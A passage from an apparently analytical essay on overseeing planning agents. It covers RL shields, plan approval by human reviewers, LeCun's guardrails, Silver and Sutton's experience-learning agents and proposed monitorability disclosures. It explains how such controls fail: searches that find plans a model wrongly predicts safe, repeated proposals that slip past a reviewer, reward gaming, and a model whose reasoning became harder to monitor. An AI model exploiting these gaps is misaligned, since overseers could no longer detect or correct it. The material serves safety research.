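A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. If the shield acts afterwards, the agent can rank several actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. Building the shield for the 9 by 9 grid took two seconds, and building one for a larger grid with a moving opponent took 0.6 seconds. In both grids, only robots without a shield received penalties for breaking the rules. The shield has to stay on after training, because a robot may never learn to avoid mistakes that the shield always corrects.

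An overseer can use a shield without understanding how the agent chooses its actions, so a shield could also control a neural network or a language model. Shielding a language model with tools is harder than shielding a search agent in a game, because someone would have to define which commands are unsafe in each state of the computer.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where the developer does not know how likely each outcome is. Suppose a robot crosses an icy square 20 times without slipping. The observed risk is zero, but the paper's 95% confidence interval for a single outcome extends to about 17%. After 1,000 safe crossings, it extends to about 0.4%. The shield assumes the worst probabilities within such intervals and caps the agent's total risk at a fixed level.

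They tested it in two versions each of three environments, including Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 trials of each action in each state. Shields that treated the observed frequencies as the true probabilities often let the agent break the rule more than the limit allowed, unless the number of trials was large. The cautious shields stayed within the limit but earned less reward when data were scarce. In one version of Pac-Man, the smaller samples were not enough to build a cautious shield. Each safety figure comes from only 15 test episodes, averaged over three training runs, so the main support for the guarantee is the proof.

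The proof also requires the developer to know either which events can happen or how rare the rarest one is. Trials alone cannot supply this information, because an event that never occurred in them may still be possible. A player in a game it hasn't seen before knows neither, and collecting the data would use up most of its allowed actions.

### Approving a plan before the agent carries it out

A human reviewer can object to harms that no rule mentions. In the maze with wet paint on the floor, a person who sees the proposed route would notice that it crosses the paint.

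The reviewer's approval covers only the plan they reviewed. Suppose the agent has permission to go east and up the right-hand column, and a trolley blocks the column after three moves. The agent could continue with a plan that no longer works, or stop and ask again. If it searches again and acts on the result, it is following a plan nobody has approved.

OLETS and MuZero search again at every move, even if nothing unexpected has happened. If each five-action forecast were 87% accurate, like the Sokoban forecasts, and mistakes were independent, ten in a row would all be right only about a quarter of the time, so a reviewer who approved 50 moves in advance would often see different ones made. Approving moves one at a time would solve this, but at ten seconds each, a game of 1,000 moves would take almost three hours, while the video game contest allows 40 seconds for that many.

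Letting an agent propose a different plan after each rejection creates another weakness. If a reviewer mistakenly approves 5% of harmful plans and its mistakes are independent, there is a 64% chance that it will approve at least one of 20 harmful plans. An operator can reduce this risk by limiting the number of proposals and sending cases with repeated rejections to a second reviewer.

The reviewer could instead approve an area and a purpose, such as any route to the exit that avoids the flowerbed. The agent could then replan freely within those limits but would have to stop at the edge. This is practical, but it turns the approval into a shield for one task, and the reviewer again has to anticipate the danger.

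### LeCun's guardrails

In *World Models* (2026), the slides for a lecture at Brown University, LeCun proposes putting the limits inside the agent's search. The agent uses a learned forward model, which he calls a world model, to search for a sequence of actions whose predicted result completes the task. One cost function measures how far the final state is from the goal, and "guardrail" cost functions apply to the predicted states along the way. Longer plans have several levels, each with its own guardrails. For example, a trip from New York to Paris includes getting to the airport, which includes finding a taxi.

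LeCun argues that an agent should know what an action will do before taking it. Producing actions without predicting their consequences "might be dangerous", he said in a lecture reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). In an earlier talk, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are safe by design and contrasted them with language models, which developers make safe by fine-tuning. This design makes oversight easier because an operator could add a guardrail without retraining the agent, and overseers could check a log to see whether the search applied it to every simulated step.

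The slides describe guardrails as both constraints and costs, but the two can lead to different behaviour. In the maze with the flowerbed, the route through the flowers takes four moves and the detour takes eight. If each move adds one point and trampling the flowers adds three, the agent tramples them, because that route totals seven points and the detour totals eight. A penalty of five points would prevent this, but not in a larger garden where the detour takes 20 extra moves. A strict constraint keeps the agent off the flowers however long the detour is, but it may leave the agent with no permitted route.

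The harder problem is that a guardrail acts on predictions. An agent that compares thousands of plans will tend to find those the forward model wrongly predicts to be safe, just as it finds those the evaluation function overrates. LeCun also wants the forward model to leave out details it cannot predict, and argues that the search should take place in an abstract learned representation instead of language. People might not be able to read the simulated states, and the missing details might include a danger. The guardrail would then need a trained network to recognise danger in those states, and overseers would have to test that network too.

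LeCun says future systems should also estimate how reliable their own predictions are, which could help with this. However, when discussing curiosity and scientific discovery, he recommends that a system try actions with uncertain outcomes to learn from them. That is good advice in those settings, but a robot near people would need to avoid actions with uncertain outcomes if they could injure someone.

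His contrast with language models is also out of date. According to the slides, agents built on language models cannot imagine the effects of their actions, but GPT-6 Astra wrote simulators for the ARC-AGI-3 games and compared their predictions with what happened. Guardrails could therefore apply to the planners that a language model writes, if its harness made the model use them.

### Silver and Sutton's agents

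David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, expect the most capable agents to learn mainly from their own experience. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes agents that learn continuously for years and receive rewards from measurable results, such as a patient's heart rate or a student's exam marks. Silver and Sutton think human language is highly unlikely to be the best medium for thought. They suggest that an agent might discover a better one and plan with a learned world model, though they allow that planning could also use language models.

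They acknowledge that agents acting on their own for long periods give people fewer opportunities to intervene, and that moving away from human ways of thinking may make AI systems "harder to interpret". Silver has kept to this direction in 2026. His company wants to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence", according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*.

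Silver and Sutton base their case for safety on correcting an agent's reward over time. A neural network would choose which measurements count as reward, and user feedback would adjust that network. If an agent began to make too many paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They add that real experiments take time, which may slow AI self-improvement, and that nothing guarantees perfect alignment.

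An investor quoted in WIRED's April 2026 interview with Silver, *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, suggests that Silver believes his approach may be a better route to aligned AI because it depends less on learning from human behaviour. Silver says that developers can watch what behaviour emerges in situations involving lesser intelligences. Such tests would be useful, but they could miss a difference in purpose like the one between the two maze programs, which appears only when the surroundings change.

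Comments on the AI Alignment Forum post *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment* debate whether correction by trial and error is enough. One commenter argues that developers can fix reward gaming in the cases they test and still see the agent fail in more extreme ones. The post's author replies that an agent that keeps learning becomes familiar with new situations as it encounters them, but accepts two exceptions: irreversible actions and situations that the agent deliberately avoids. Many of the harms that most need an overseer come from irreversible actions.

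Continuous learning could also make test results out of date. OLETS's code stays the same after testing, but an agent that learns every day may have a different forward model and evaluation function a week later. Its goal would change too, and the overseer could no longer read it in a line of code because a network would define the reward. The operator would have to repeat the tests on a schedule, save old versions for comparison and suspend learning if the results got worse.

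### What developers could disclose

Developers of language models now depend heavily on readable reasoning to detect misbehaviour. In November 2026, Davies and Bearman proposed that developers regularly report whether five conditions for this kind of monitoring still hold. The last column of the table gives each condition's nearest equivalent for a search agent, which is not part of their proposal.

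| Condition | Proposed disclosure | Equivalent for a search agent |
|---|---|---|
| The text exists, and the model needs it for complex reasoning | Access for qualified outsiders to the raw text and details of the architecture | Access to the full log, and how often the search overrules the network's first choice |
| People can read it | A legibility score from 0 to 4 | How many simulated states a person can decode |
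| It reflects the model's real reasoning | Results of several kinds of faithfulness test | Whether a rerun from the log gives the same move |
| A monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour that the monitor misses | The same share, for a monitor that reads the search record |
| It adds something to watching actions alone | A monitor's results with and without the text | A monitor's results with and without the search record |

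A search agent has its clearest advantage on the third condition, because a rerun can check the whole path from visit counts to move. AlphaZero would do much better than MuZero on readability. There is no good evidence on the fourth condition, because the monitor researchers tested on search statistics predicted wins, not harm. The Sokoban forecasts are encouraging for the fifth condition, but forecasting an agent's actions is only part of detecting misbehaviour.

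Davies and Bearman chose their five disclosures from 21 candidates, based partly on how informative they were and partly on how easily a company could adopt them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each leave out some of the five, although each disclosure has been reported by at least one of them. The companies use different tests, so outsiders cannot easily compare their scores, and Davies and Bearman want evaluators with deeper access to repeat the audit. They also note that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after reporting that it was harder to monitor, which suggests that bad publicity alone may not keep reasoning readable.

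A company whose agents write no chain of thought would fail the first condition and have nothing to report for the other four. Outsiders would learn that the usual monitoring does not work, but they would not learn whether the search record could replace it. They would need both sets of disclosures and every version of the program if a language model writes its own search program.

The table below compares the five arrangements of search and learning. "Measured" marks a result from a published test, usually in one or a few games, and "inferred" marks a conclusion drawn from how the design works.

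| Arrangement | Legibility | Monitorability | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written search and values (OLETS) | High, because a person can read every term (inferred) | Weak for winning, with a best live score of 0.53 (measured); unknown for harm | A copy with the same seed and budget repeats the move (inferred); searching one half-move deeper changed about 16% of DarkThought's choices (measured) |
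| Search with a learned evaluation (AlphaZero, KataGo) | Partial; grandmasters' puzzle scores rose from 25% to 47% after they studied AlphaZero's solutions (measured) | Poor for the network's own errors; KataGo's confidence often fell only one move before it lost the ring (measured) | A copy with the same seed and budget repeats the move (inferred) |
| Search in a learned model (MuZero) | Low for simulated states; the ball was missing from decoded Breakout screens (measured) | Plans improved forecasts of a harmless event in Sokoban (measured); unknown for harm | Forecasts of five actions were right 87% of the time with the plan and 40% without it (measured) |
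| Search code written by a language model (GPT-6 Astra) | High for saved code, lower for the reasons behind it (inferred) | Astra's chain of thought contained less evidence of misbehaviour than earlier models' (measured); saved code should help (inferred) | Good while the program stays the same, poor for when the model will rewrite it (inferred) |
| Search-like computation inside a network (DRC) | Low without special tools; probes found planned routes in Sokoban (measured) | Internal numbers did not improve forecasts of a harmless event (measured); unknown for harm | Running the agent in an accurate simulator gave better forecasts than MuZero's plans did for MuZero (measured) |
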